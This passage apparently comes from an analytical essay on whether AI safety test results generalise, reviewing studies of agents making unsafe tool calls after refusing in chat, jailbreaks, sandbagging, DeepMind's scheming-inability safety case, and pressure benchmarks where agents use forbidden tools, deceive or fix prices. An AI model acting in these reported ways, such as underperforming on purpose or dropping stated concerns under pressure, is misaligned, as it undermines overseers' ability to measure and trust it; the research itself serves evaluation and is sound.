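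Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a similar gap in five open-weight models. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools, and chat with tools plus extra pressure or a jailbreak. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, for example by leaving out a required approval. The table compares plain chat with the ordinary tool version. Its last column is calculated from the published rates.

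| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on requests refused in chat | Unsafe call on requests not refused in chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Qwen3 and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen3 was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe tool call on a request it had refused. Command-R looks safest only because it rarely used tools. It called one on 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Adding pressure to the tool version made less difference than adding tools had. It raised the rate of unsafe calls on refused requests by 14 percentage points in Qwen3 and 6 in Mistral, left it unchanged in two models and slightly lowered it in Gemma.

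The experiment cannot isolate the effect of tools, because the versions with tools also named the tools the model was meant to use. The models tested are also much weaker than the best models of 2026.

To look for the cause, Gupta and colleagues then identified a direction in each model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and measured how strongly each request activated it. When the models had tools, the activation fell in four of the five. In Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma the direction stayed much the same, which suggests a difference of degree. In Llama and Command-R it changed substantially, which looks more like a difference of kind.

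Restoring the activation to its chat level prevented 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma but only 13% to 34% in the other models, mostly by stopping them from calling tools at all. A weakened signal is therefore at most part of the explanation. The direction is also an imperfect measure of refusal, because removing it made Qwen3 and Gemma refuse more often.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six more capable models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared what each model wrote with what it did in the same agent session, so their results do not directly measure the gap between chat and agents. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden tool call in 79% of the sessions that ended in a written refusal, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators who graded only the text would have counted all these sessions as refusals.

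Encouraging tool use made five of the six models less safe. But the share of DeepSeek V3.2's sessions without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, mainly because the model used tools less, which the researchers could not explain. An evaluator who ranked the prompts from weakest to strongest test by how much they encouraged tool use would have had the right order for every model except DeepSeek V3.2.

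Scaffolds can also make the same model more or less safe. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no harmful requests at first, perhaps partly because their scaffold gave them no explicit way to refuse. When the researchers added a safety-reasoning step and a refusal option, both agents refused over 90% of harmful requests. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that a scaffold called DrugAgent raised the success rate of attacks by 70 percentage points compared with the model alone, while lowering accuracy on a science benchmark by 34 points. A test of an agent in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence about the same model in another, and a developer that sells access to a model cannot test every scaffold its customers will build.

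### What chat results can still show

Defenders of simpler tests can reply that a bad result in chat is still a warning, even if a good one is no reassurance. Gupta and colleagues' figures support this. All five models made unsafe calls more often on requests they had not refused in chat than on requests they had refused. The rate was about twice as high for Llama, but the difference for Command-R was small enough to be chance. Without a jailbreak, the four models in *AgentHarm* also ranked in the same order in chat as they did as agents.

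This is roughly the positive form of the a fortiori argument, with chat as the weaker condition and tool use as the stronger one. It holds only as a tendency. Mistral made no unsafe call on 59% of the requests it had failed to refuse in chat. The ranking in *AgentHarm* also did not hold under the jailbreak, where Claude 3 Haiku refused most often as an agent but only tied for second in chat. A bad chat result is therefore a good reason to test the agent, but it does not reliably show how often the agent will misbehave.

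A bad chat result may also overstate the danger if the agent lacks the skill to do what it agrees to. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 0.8% of the malicious tasks in *AgentHarm* but earned 62.2% of the available score for completing them. It lost points partly because it invented details when calling tools and struggled to recover from the errors.

A good result in chat may be even weaker evidence of how a model will behave with tools than it seems. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those that cite a lack of tools. If a model declines to send a threatening email because it has no email account, its refusal doesn't show what it would do with one. Evaluators extrapolating from chat should at least count the two kinds of refusal separately.

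### The limits of realism

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that evaluators should put agents in realistic situations with real opportunities to misbehave. This is often unsafe. Andriushchenko and colleagues used imitation tools so that no agent could contact a real forger, but they acknowledge that this made the tasks easier and less realistic, and they call the tasks "proxies for harm".

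In reply, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that a perfectly realistic test could cause the harm it is supposed to prevent, but argue that current tests could become much more realistic without becoming much more dangerous. Evaluators can give agents goals that are unlikely to do damage, confine them to closed environments, or set up mock targets for them to attack. The argument seems right for a coding agent repairing a copy of a system. It is less reassuring for agents skilled at breaking out of closed environments, as the break-in at Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation showed.

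The company could replay a past outage on a copy of its systems, with the original files, logs and messages. This would remove many of the differences between a questionnaire and a live repair. But no customers would be waiting, and the agent might recognise the replay as a test.

Even a test in a live outage would require an assumption about the next outage. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge this when they discuss situation-generalization. A few tests can show that a car is safe to drive, because it will behave similarly on most other roads. An agent's behaviour varies much more between situations, and a few serious failures can make it unsafe. They therefore doubt that anyone has enough evidence to generalise about an agent's safety across many situations. They prefer *AgentHarm* and similar tests to questionnaires, but say nobody has yet shown that these tests measure what they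 are meant to measure. They suggest trying them on models whose behaviour is already known.

Their argument therefore best supports shortening the extrapolation, since no test can eliminate it. A replayed outage requires fewer assumptions than a questionnaire, but the company still needs evidence that an agent that stays honest in replays also stays honest in live repairs. It could collect some at levels 1 to 3, where live repairs are less risky, by replaying the same repairs and comparing how often the agent cheats in the replays and the live repairs. Similar rates would support using replays at level 5, although the company would still have to assume that an hour's deadline affects replays and live repairs in the same way.

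## Does failure on easier tasks predict failure on harder ones?

An agent that cannot repair a small fault in a replayed outage seems very unlikely to repair a large one in a live outage. Evaluators reason this way whenever they cannot stage the real task and give the system an easier one instead. This is the positive form of the a fortiori argument, with failure as the effect, and most inability arguments depend on it. It works if tasks can be put in a single order from easy to hard, such that a system that fails one task also fails every harder one.

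### A single order of difficulty

The social scientist Louis Guttman described the strictest kind of order, now called a *Guttman scale*, in which anyone who solves an item also solves every easier one. Suppose the company ranks five repairs from easiest to hardest. An agent can succeed or fail at each, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of results. Only six fit a Guttman scale: the agent completes none of the repairs, only the first, only the first two, and so on up to all five. If the repairs form a Guttman scale and the agent fails the third, the company can be certain that it would also fail the fourth and fifth.

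People and language models both occasionally slip, so few real results are this tidy. Robert Mokken's 1970 model replaces the certainties with probabilities. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each system has one ability and each question one difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer never falls as ability rises relative to difficulty. Item response theory also specifies the shape of the curve relating ability to the chance of a correct answer, for example with the formula σ(a(θ − b)) described earlier.

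That formula guarantees the same order of difficulty for every system only if a, which sets how sharply success gives way to failure, is the same for every task. Take an easier task with b = 0 and a = 0.5, and a harder one with b = 1 and a = 2. A system with ability θ = 0 solves the easier task 50% of the time and the harder one 12% of the time, while a system with θ = 3 solves them 82% and 98% of the time, respectively. The easier task might contain an ambiguous instruction that causes weak and strong systems alike to fail. The order that evaluators find on weak systems can therefore reverse for a strong one, even though success on each task rises smoothly with ability.

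Huang and colleagues wanted to shrink large benchmarks to a few representative questions, which is easier if the questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. To check this, they ran 20 language models repeatedly on four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense (MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Winogrande and HellaSwag) and plotted each model's success rate against an estimate of each question's difficulty. On every benchmark, each model's success rate was high on easy questions, dropped around a certain difficulty, and stayed low on harder questions. The drop came at a higher difficulty for stronger models.

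This evidence for a single order of difficulty is weaker than it may seem. Questions are estimated to be hard because models tend to fail them, so success rates were almost bound to fall as estimated difficulty rose. The trend lines are also moving averages, which hide individual questions that don't fit the order.

A single order of difficulty suited all 20 models. If some models had done better on language questions and others on mathematics, one order could not have produced such similar curves. A developer could probably use existing models' results to rank a benchmark's questions by difficulty for a new model of the same general kind.

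### When a system solves the harder question

A better test ranks questions by difficulty without relying on anyone's results. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConsisEval, a benchmark of 732 pairs of questions in mathematics, coding and following instructions. The hard question in each pair requires the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one, plus more. In one pair, the easy question says that John has two houses with three bedrooms each and asks for the number of bedrooms. The hard question adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. GPT-4 wrote candidates for the hard questions, and human annotators chose, checked and corrected them.

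The researchers summarise each model's results in a *consistency score*, the chance that the model solves the easy question in a pair given that it has solved the hard one:

CS = Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ),

where P(aᵢ) and P(bᵢ) are the model's chances of solving the easy and hard questions of pair i in a single attempt. Suppose a model solves the hard questions in two pairs with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the easy ones with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Its score is (0.72 + 0.12)/1.0 = 84%. The model is better at the easy question in both pairs, so a score below 100% does not prove that the order has reversed. It proves only that the results do not fit a Guttman scale.

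GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score of the 19 models. When it solved the hard question in a pair, it also solved the easy one 92.2% of the time on average. But it solved an average of 88.6% of all easy questions, so knowing that it had solved the hard question raised the chance that it would solve the easy one by less than four percentage points.

An inability argument needs the opposite conditional probability, the chance that a model fails the hard question once it has failed the easy one. On a Guttman scale both probabilities are 100%, but otherwise they can differ greatly. The published averages are enough to calculate the second one, because

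P(solves hard, given that it fails easy) = P(solves hard) × (1 − CS) / (1 − P(solves easy)).

For GPT-4 Turbo's coding results, this gives 0.808 × 0.119/0.145 ≈ 0.66. The table compares the strongest model with a much weaker one. The first three columns of figures come from Yang and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Model and subject | Solves easy | Solves hard | Consistency score | Fails hard, overall | Fails hard after failing easy |
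|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo, coding | 85.5% | 80.8% | 88.1% | 19% | 34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions | 84.2% | 74.4% | 91.8% | 26% | 61% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 96.2% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 7% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B, coding | 14.9% | 10.2% | 63.1% | 90% | 96% |
| Llama 2 7B, instructions | 43.7% | 26.6% | 75.6% | 73% | 88% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 34.3% | 4.7% | 57.9% | 95% | 97% |

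In all six rows, a model that failed the easy question was more likely to fail the hard one. But after GPT-4 Turbo failed an easy coding problem, it still had a 66% chance of solving the harder version. Llama 2 almost always failed the harder version after failing the easy one, mostly because it failed nearly all the hard coding problems.

A strong model probably seldom fails an easy question because it lacks the ability to answer it. Yang and colleagues attribute GPT-4's inconsistencies to causes such as irrelevant information in the question and misreading, which may not recur on the harder version. A single failure on an easy task is therefore least informative about the most capable systems, which weakens arguments that a system can't do a harder task because it failed an easier one. Repeated failures are better evidence, since an agent that fails the same easy task in twenty attempts,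 with the wording varied each time, has probably not just misread the question. The models studied date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, but the same reasoning applies to any system that seldom fails easy tasks.

None of this is visible in the averages. As expected, each of the 19 models solved more easy questions than hard ones in all three subjects.

*Repetition Without Exclusivity* (Cacioli, 2026) shows the same gap between averages and individual cases more cleanly. Cacioli trained 45 tiny language models on speech addressed to children. The prompts mentioned two objects, such as a cup and a book, and then named one of them again up to three times. Cacioli measured how much this raised the model's preference for the repeated word over the other one. On average, the preference grew with the number of repetitions in all nine combinations of model size and training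 length. It grew at every step in all 25 individual cases for the smallest models with the least training, but in only 12 of 25 for the largest models with the most training.

Cacioli read the probabilities directly from the models instead of sampling answers, so sampling noise cannot explain the exceptions. The experiment varies repetition rather than difficulty, and its models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones. Still, it clearly shows that an average trend can fail at one or more steps for about half the items. Safety claims often concern a single task, such as breaking into a certain kind of server, and a trend across hundreds of tasks may not hold for that one.

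### When harder questions raise the average

Sometimes a model's average accuracy rises as tasks get harder. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, gave models mathematics problems in eight languages and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. The problems had four difficulty levels, from school mathematics to the hardest Olympiad questions. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, was higher on the second level than on the easiest, rising from 4.5% to 35.7% in Swahili, from 22.9% to 41.9% in Telugu and from 47.5% to 50.9% in Bengali.

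The model had stopped following the instruction about language. It reasoned in Swahili on 89.9% of the Swahili problems at the lowest level, but on only 1.9% at the next level. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that harder problems made the model switch to a language in which it reasons better. Their explanation fits well with the pattern discussed in the previous section, where stronger conditions replace one way of behaving with another, but the comparison does not prove it, because the problems changed along with the language. A direct test would have the model solve the easy Swahili problems while reasoning in English.

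An evaluator who saw 4.5% on school mathematics in Swahili could easily conclude that university mathematics was out of reach. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether success means a correct answer or a correct answer in the requested language. In the published figures for Bengali, the model answered 47.5% of problems correctly at the lowest level and gave 98.1% of its answers in Bengali, so at least 45.6% of its answers (47.5 + 98.1 − 100) were both correct and in Bengali. At the next level, it answered slightly more problems correctly, but only 0.5% of its answers were in Bengali, so at most 0.5% were both.

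The reversal also depends on the model. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a larger model, did not suddenly change language at any difficulty level. For example, it never reasoned in Arabic when asked to, even on the easiest problems, so it could not switch away from Arabic on harder ones. An evaluator could not have predicted from the difficulty levels alone which of the two models would do better on harder problems.

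### Harder for whom?

Evaluators generally rank tasks by how difficult they are for people, treating school mathematics as easier than university mathematics, for example. METR uses the time people take to complete a task, although Nguyen and Fithian found that these times do not always track difficulty for agents. The main alternative is to rank tasks by how often existing models fail them, as Huang and colleagues did.

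In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) compared difficulty rankings based on human results with rankings based on language models' results. For 60 models, they trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations, to predict a problem's difficulty before the model began to answer it. For competition mathematics, rated by human results, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. For school word problems, rated by language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58.

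Models therefore seem to contain a good deal of information about what people find hard, and less about what other models find hard. However, the human and model ratings cover different problems. If the school problems differ less in difficulty, their order would be harder to predict whether people or models had rated them. The correlation was 0.81 for programming problems rated by human results, which suggests that the high figure is not limited to competition mathematics.

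When Lugoloobi and Russell trained a small model to get better at mathematics, its internal signal of how hard people find a problem grew stronger, while its signal of how hard models find it grew weaker. They conclude that difficulty rankings based on models' results become misaligned as models improve. A list of tasks that last year's agents found easy and hard may therefore be a poor guide to this year's agents. Human ratings are more stable, but they can still be wrong for a particular system, because a model can accurately represent that people find a problem hard and still solve it.

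In another experiment, the researchers shifted the small model's activations towards the "easy" end of the scale while it worked on a fixed set of problems. Its accuracy rose at every level of predicted difficulty. The model also wrote more code and shorter answers, and it solved one problem where it had previously repeated a single word until it ran out of space. The shift may have had other effects, but the result suggests that the internal signal of difficulty can affect how a model works on a problem. If so, an easier proxy task could lead a system to use a different method than it would on the real task.

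### Building an inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

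The developer starts by listing *risk models*, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps someone without technical skills to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. The developer must examine at least the easiest risk models, which need the least sophisticated abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* argues a fortiori that a system incapable of the easiest risky actions is "very likely to be incapable of more difficult actions".

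Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks for each risk model. The example uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. One set of exercises covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. The attack needs both skills, so a low enough score on either set should be reassuring. Experts or experiments with people determine how an apprentice would score, and the developer sets its thresholds accordingly. Finally, the developer tests the model in several ways, which may include letting it work alone as an agent and having it help people. An agent that gets stuck halfway through an exercise might still help a person get further than they would have alone.

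This argument infers that an agent that fails at the easiest attacks would also fail at harder ones, and that an agent that fails at practice exercises would also fail at real attacks. Both difficulty rankings come largely from human experience. Suppose the easiest attack for a person involves clicking through a company's website, while a harder one involves reading thousands of lines of code. An agent that sees screens poorly but reads code well could fail at the first and succeed at the second. METR found much shorter time horizons for visual computer use, which makes this quite plausible.

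Uneven abilities also let a developer choose which failures to report, since one who looks long enough can probably find an easy task that the system fails. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks on which the model does badly, and recommend having outsiders check the selection. The choice would matter little if the tasks formed a true Guttman scale, because failing any task would then mean failing every harder one.

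The template applies the argument only to conventional attacks. Nobody can rank a new kind of attack by difficulty before it exists, so Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and on plans to take the system offline. They acknowledge that harm could happen before the developer can respond. A developer also cannot withdraw a model whose weights anyone can download.

They treat each claim in the argument as true or false, but suggest that future versions assign probabilities. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that it scored the tests correctly, 90% sure that it drew out the model's full ability, 85% sure that the exercises represent real attacks and 90% sure that it identified the easiest risk models. Subtracting each chance of error from 1, as in the earlier formula, gives 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.60. The developer can therefore be sure only that the conclusion is at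 least 60% likely to be true, even though it is at least 85% confident in each claim.

### Why a failed test is only a lower bound

A success proves that a system can do something, while a failure proves only that it did not do it with the prompts, tools and effort that the evaluators used. Let m(x) be the success rate that evaluators measure on task x, and k(x) the rate that the system would reach with the best possible prompts, tools and further training. Apart from sampling error and mistakes in scoring, m(x) ≤ k(x). The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on capability, but an inability argument needs an upper bound. To show that a system cannot do a hard task h because it cannot do an easier task e, the developer needs

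k(h) ≤ k(e) < c,

where c is the lowest success rate that would be dangerous. The test establishes only that m(e) < c. Even if difficulty is perfectly monotone, the argument fails if k(e) is above c.

Goemans and colleagues divide the causes of a low measured score into two kinds, the first of which is a lack of effort or skill by the evaluators. When the threat is a sophisticated attacker, they expect evaluators to give the model tools and a scaffold, fine-tune it on examples of the task, watch public leaderboards for better methods, and keep trying new prompts until further work brings little improvement. Gaps remain because some developers keep their methods secret and a government may have private data on software weaknesses that would make better training examples.

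The second cause is *sandbagging*, in which a system deliberately performs worse than it can, for instance to avoid being shut down. Fine-tuning is the main check here too. Training a sandbagging system on successful solutions should raise its score sharply. But if the examples suit the system badly, it may still withhold a different solution that the evaluators have not thought of. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of the time and of limited relevance to misuse by people. It matters much more when the system itself may be working against its developer.

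Developers can respond with a safety margin. Suppose a company's experts judge that its agent would be dangerous if it could solve 60% of a set of hacking exercises, and that better prompts and tools might add up to 20 percentage points to its measured score. The company then sets its limit at 40%, and an agent that scores 15% passes comfortably. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds of this kind for both secret methods and private data. Evaluators can then fall short of drawing out a system's full ability, as long as they are confident that the shortfall is no larger than the margin.

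That confidence is hard to justify. A 20-point margin would have been far too small for the scaffold that helped a model solve number puzzles. A margin on the easy task also does not protect against a system that does better on the hard one. The Swahili problems would have needed a margin of at least 31 points, and nobody would have known that from the easy problems.

The AI Security Institute considers the template a good argument for clearly weak systems, but says confidence should fall as scores approach the threshold, because errors in the tests and thresholds then matter more. An agent that scores 38% is within the company's limit, but the company would have much less reason to trust the argument than if the agent had scored 15%. The institute expects developers of more capable systems to need further arguments, for example that safeguards would prevent misuse.

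### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, lacked the ability to cause severe harm through *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument with a method from other safety-critical industries, and described their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

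The argument combines two claims. The first is that a misaligned system would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, roughly an understanding of itself and its circumstances, to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on proxy tasks for both. If both claims are true, the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its goals. This avoids having to prove that its goals are good, which would be much harder.

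Weak prompting or sandbagging could spoil both sets of tests at once, which would weaken the safeguard of requiring only one missing ability. Suppose each ability has an 80% chance of being absent. The chance that at least one is absent is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 if the two are independent, but 0.80 if the two claims are always both true or both false. Barrett and colleagues point out that the case contains no proof that the model was not sandbagging, and that the stealth tests are less independent than one might assume from their number.

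The reviewers then assessed how strongly the test results supported each claim by asking whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth or the relevant kinds of situational awareness on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They judged the support to be weak for the claim that matters, which is that the model lacked these abilities in real use.

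They declined to give numbers because any estimates would have been too subjective, but invented numbers can illustrate how the same results support one claim more strongly than another. The narrow claim is that the model cannot do well on the proxy tasks. If a model that cannot do well on them fails 95% of the time, and one that can fails 10% of the time through bad luck or poor prompting, then starting from even odds, a failure raises the probability of the narrow claim to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%. The broader claim is that the model lacks the ability in real use. If a model with that ability would fail the tests 50% of the time, because real use offers more tools, memory and context, and a model without it would still fail 95% of the time, the same failure raises the probability of the broader claim to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%.

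DeepMind did not specify whether the case covered only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory and tools. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which employs about 185,000 people and has products used around the world. Without these details, nobody can tell how much the target conditions differ from the test conditions.

Barrett and colleagues also challenged the first branch. DeepMind argued that normal oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a system under similar oversight would need at least top human-level stealth to succeed. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy because the case included no detailed threat modelling or examples to support it. They added that AI systems can act faster than employees, produce more than people can review and make the same error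 in many places at once.

Their counter-examples are two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and caused losses of over $460 million. Both accidents required access to an important system and one failure of the usual checks, but no stealth.

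The strength of these examples depends on what counts as severe harm. DeepMind's case did not define the term, so the reviewers used their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike outage meets this threshold, but the Knight Capital losses do not. Neither accident would qualify under an earlier DeepMind paper, which described severe harms as ones that significantly harm humanity. CrowdStrike also recovered because its staff wanted to fix the problem, whereas a scheming system might need stealth to keep doing damage once people had noticed it. The examples refute the general claim that people under normal oversight cannot cause harm on the reviewers' scale, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophes that take weeks or months to unfold.

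The reviewers held the case to the standard of a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or published it only as research. They also deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, as a check on the developers' bias. They praised the case for its clear structure, its public evaluations and its list of some of its possible flaws. Their most general objection, which would apply to any inability argument of this kind, was that testing a system's behaviour without understanding its inner workings cannot on its own provide enough assurance when the possible harm is this serious.

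An inability argument can also become outdated as models improve. According to the reviewers, the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes *alert thresholds*, set low enough that if one model stays below them, DeepMind can assume that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the dangerous level. Whether that margin is large enough depends on how fast the relevant abilities improve. Developers have commercial reasons to improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, because these also make a model more useful to customers. Barrett and colleagues therefore want an inability argument to specify in advance what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

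## Does more pressure produce more misbehaviour?

Tests of pressure measure forbidden actions, such as cheating, rather than failed tasks. Most experiments find more misbehaviour with pressure than without it. But most compare only two conditions, and some kinds of pressure have made models behave better.

### Thirteen levels of pressure

*PropensityBench*, in which the permitted tool fails and the forbidden one works, has the most finely graded scale of pressure. Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models on 979 scenarios, each under six kinds of pressure: time, money, threats to the agent's continued existence, offers of power, loss of resources and weakening oversight. Level 0 contains only the task. Each of the twelve pressure messages then starts a new level, which lasts up to twelve turns.

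On average, the models had used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of sessions before any pressure message arrived and in 46.9% by the end of level 12. This figure is cumulative and could not have fallen, since sessions end at the first misuse. It rose for all twelve models, and three repetitions of the evaluation gave almost identical results.

A more informative measure is, of the sessions that reach each level, the share that end there with the agent using the forbidden tool. The table gives approximate percentages for five models, calculated from the published averages.

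| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 | Level 12 | All levels together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 33.9 | 25.9 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 28.3 | 29.3 | 19.3 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 46.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 12.2 |
| o3 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10.5 |

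By this measure, all five curves fall somewhere, and four are close to zero by level 12. That does not prove that strong pressure works less well than weak pressure. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of giving in at every level in half of the scenarios, and no chance in the other half. It gives in during 25% of sessions at the first level. A smaller share of the sessions that continue use scenarios in which it is vulnerable, so the rate falls to about 17% at the second level and 10% at the third, although the pressure has the same effect each time.

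*PropensityBench* doesn't show whether more pressure ever makes a model misbehave less. It also doesn't directly test whether more pressure produces more misbehaviour, because an agent that uses the forbidden tool at level 3 never reaches level 8. To plot misbehaviour against pressure, evaluators would have to start new sessions at each level.

Failed attempts also accumulate as pressure rises. An agent at level 12 may have seen the permitted tool fail dozens of times, and might have given up on it even without threats. The pressure messages probably have their own effect, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after one of them. Sessions with twelve neutral messages would help separate the two causes.

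The benchmark does show that a pass under mild conditions can be a poor guide to behaviour under pressure. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 both used the forbidden tool in just under 4% of sessions at level 0. By the end of level 12, the figure was 78% for Gemini and 12% for Claude. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the results without pressure, and a fortiori arguments are not meant to make such predictions.

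### Misbehaviour in simulated markets

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found that misbehaviour rose under pressure, in an experiment whose design did not guarantee a rise. Ten models acted as agents in a simulated market, earning money by posting internet memes. Each agent reads about an event, chooses a meme and picks a community to post it in. Some of the memes are harmful: they contain slurs, mock a disability or religion, present invented claims as fact, or call for violence. In the high-pressure condition, an agent can stay in the market only if it reaches a financial target. In both conditions, agents are warned that moderators may remove harmful memes.

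All ten models chose harmful memes more often in the high-pressure condition. The average increase was 14.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4 to 19.3. If pressure had no effect and each model were equally likely to move up or down, all ten would move in the same direction about 0.2% of the time.

The results for single models are much less certain. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39.13% to 60.87%, which matches 9 and 14 harmful choices out of 23, even though the paper gives its sample as 98 events. With so few choices, the 22-point rise has a margin of error of about 28 points. Mistral Small's 6.9-point increase seems to come from two extra harmful choices out of 29. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of pressure tends to increase misbehaviour, but weak evidence of how much it affects any particular model.

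The positive and negative forms both hold here for the average model. A model that chose harmful memes in the relaxed condition kept doing so in the desperate one, and a low rate in the desperate condition would have implied a low rate in the relaxed one. The experiment tested only two levels of pressure, so it can't show what happens between them or under stronger pressure.

Follow-up tests by Sakib and colleagues suggest that the rule eliminating unsuccessful agents caused most of the increase, rather than the reward or the threatening language. In another test, three models all chose harmful memes more often when advising a client than when investing for themselves, by an average of 9.1 points. An evaluator who assumed that a personal stake adds pressure, and therefore misbehaviour, would have ranked these two conditions in the wrong order. Longer exposure to the same pressure had no clear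 effect, as the models' rates of harmful choices showed no significant trend over a session in either condition.

The answer also depends on which effect is measured. In the relaxed condition, GPT-5.1 mentioned harm or risk in its reasoning every time it chose a harmful meme, but under high pressure it did so in only 43% of cases. On the counts above, harmful choices rose from 9 to 14, while those with such a mention fell from 9 to 6. A company that relied on agents' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour would have concluded that pressure made this agent behave better.

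Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied pressure that nobody had written into a prompt. In 20 runs with 13 models, agents ran competing vending-machine businesses over a simulated year. Their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. The researchers analysed 2,583 emails between the agents and classified 12.6% as misaligned, mostly for false statements of fact. Other misaligned emails proposed fixing prices, manipulated the recipient or made threats.

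When an agent's stock was low, the odds that an email it sent was misaligned were 1.58 times as high. For an agent that would otherwise send misaligned emails 12.6% of the time, that implies a rate of about 18.6%. The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high when the email received was itself misaligned. These are associations in records of ordinary play, so something else, such as a price war, could have caused both the shortage and the dishonesty. The finding still adds to the evidence that misbehaviour rises with pressure, because the scarcity arose inside the simulation, whereas a tester who writes "you will be shut down" may be measuring a reaction to those words.

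### Incentives that make models more careful

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) compared models with people. Each scenario sets a company rule against a business goal. In one, a customer breaks a new product and the warranty excludes accidents. The decision-maker can follow the rule, break it or refer the matter to a superior. Each scenario has a basic version and five others that each add one pressure, such as the chance of personal gain through a bonus or promotion.

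Seven people judged each of the 1,200 scenario versions. Human participants broke the rule in 10.9% of the basic versions and 20.1% of those offering personal gain. Kawarada and colleagues do not give an interval for this difference, but with more than a thousand decisions in each condition, it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke the rule in only 0.6% to 4.0% of the versions offering personal gain.

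GPT-5's published rates imply that it broke the rule in at most 3.7% of cases in the basic version, so its result is better described as flat than as reversed. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 provide clearer evidence of a reversal. They broke the rule in more than two thirds of the basic cases and less often when they stood to gain. The negative form fails for these two models, because a developer who offered either one a bonus and then assumed it would break the rule even less often without one would have been wrong.

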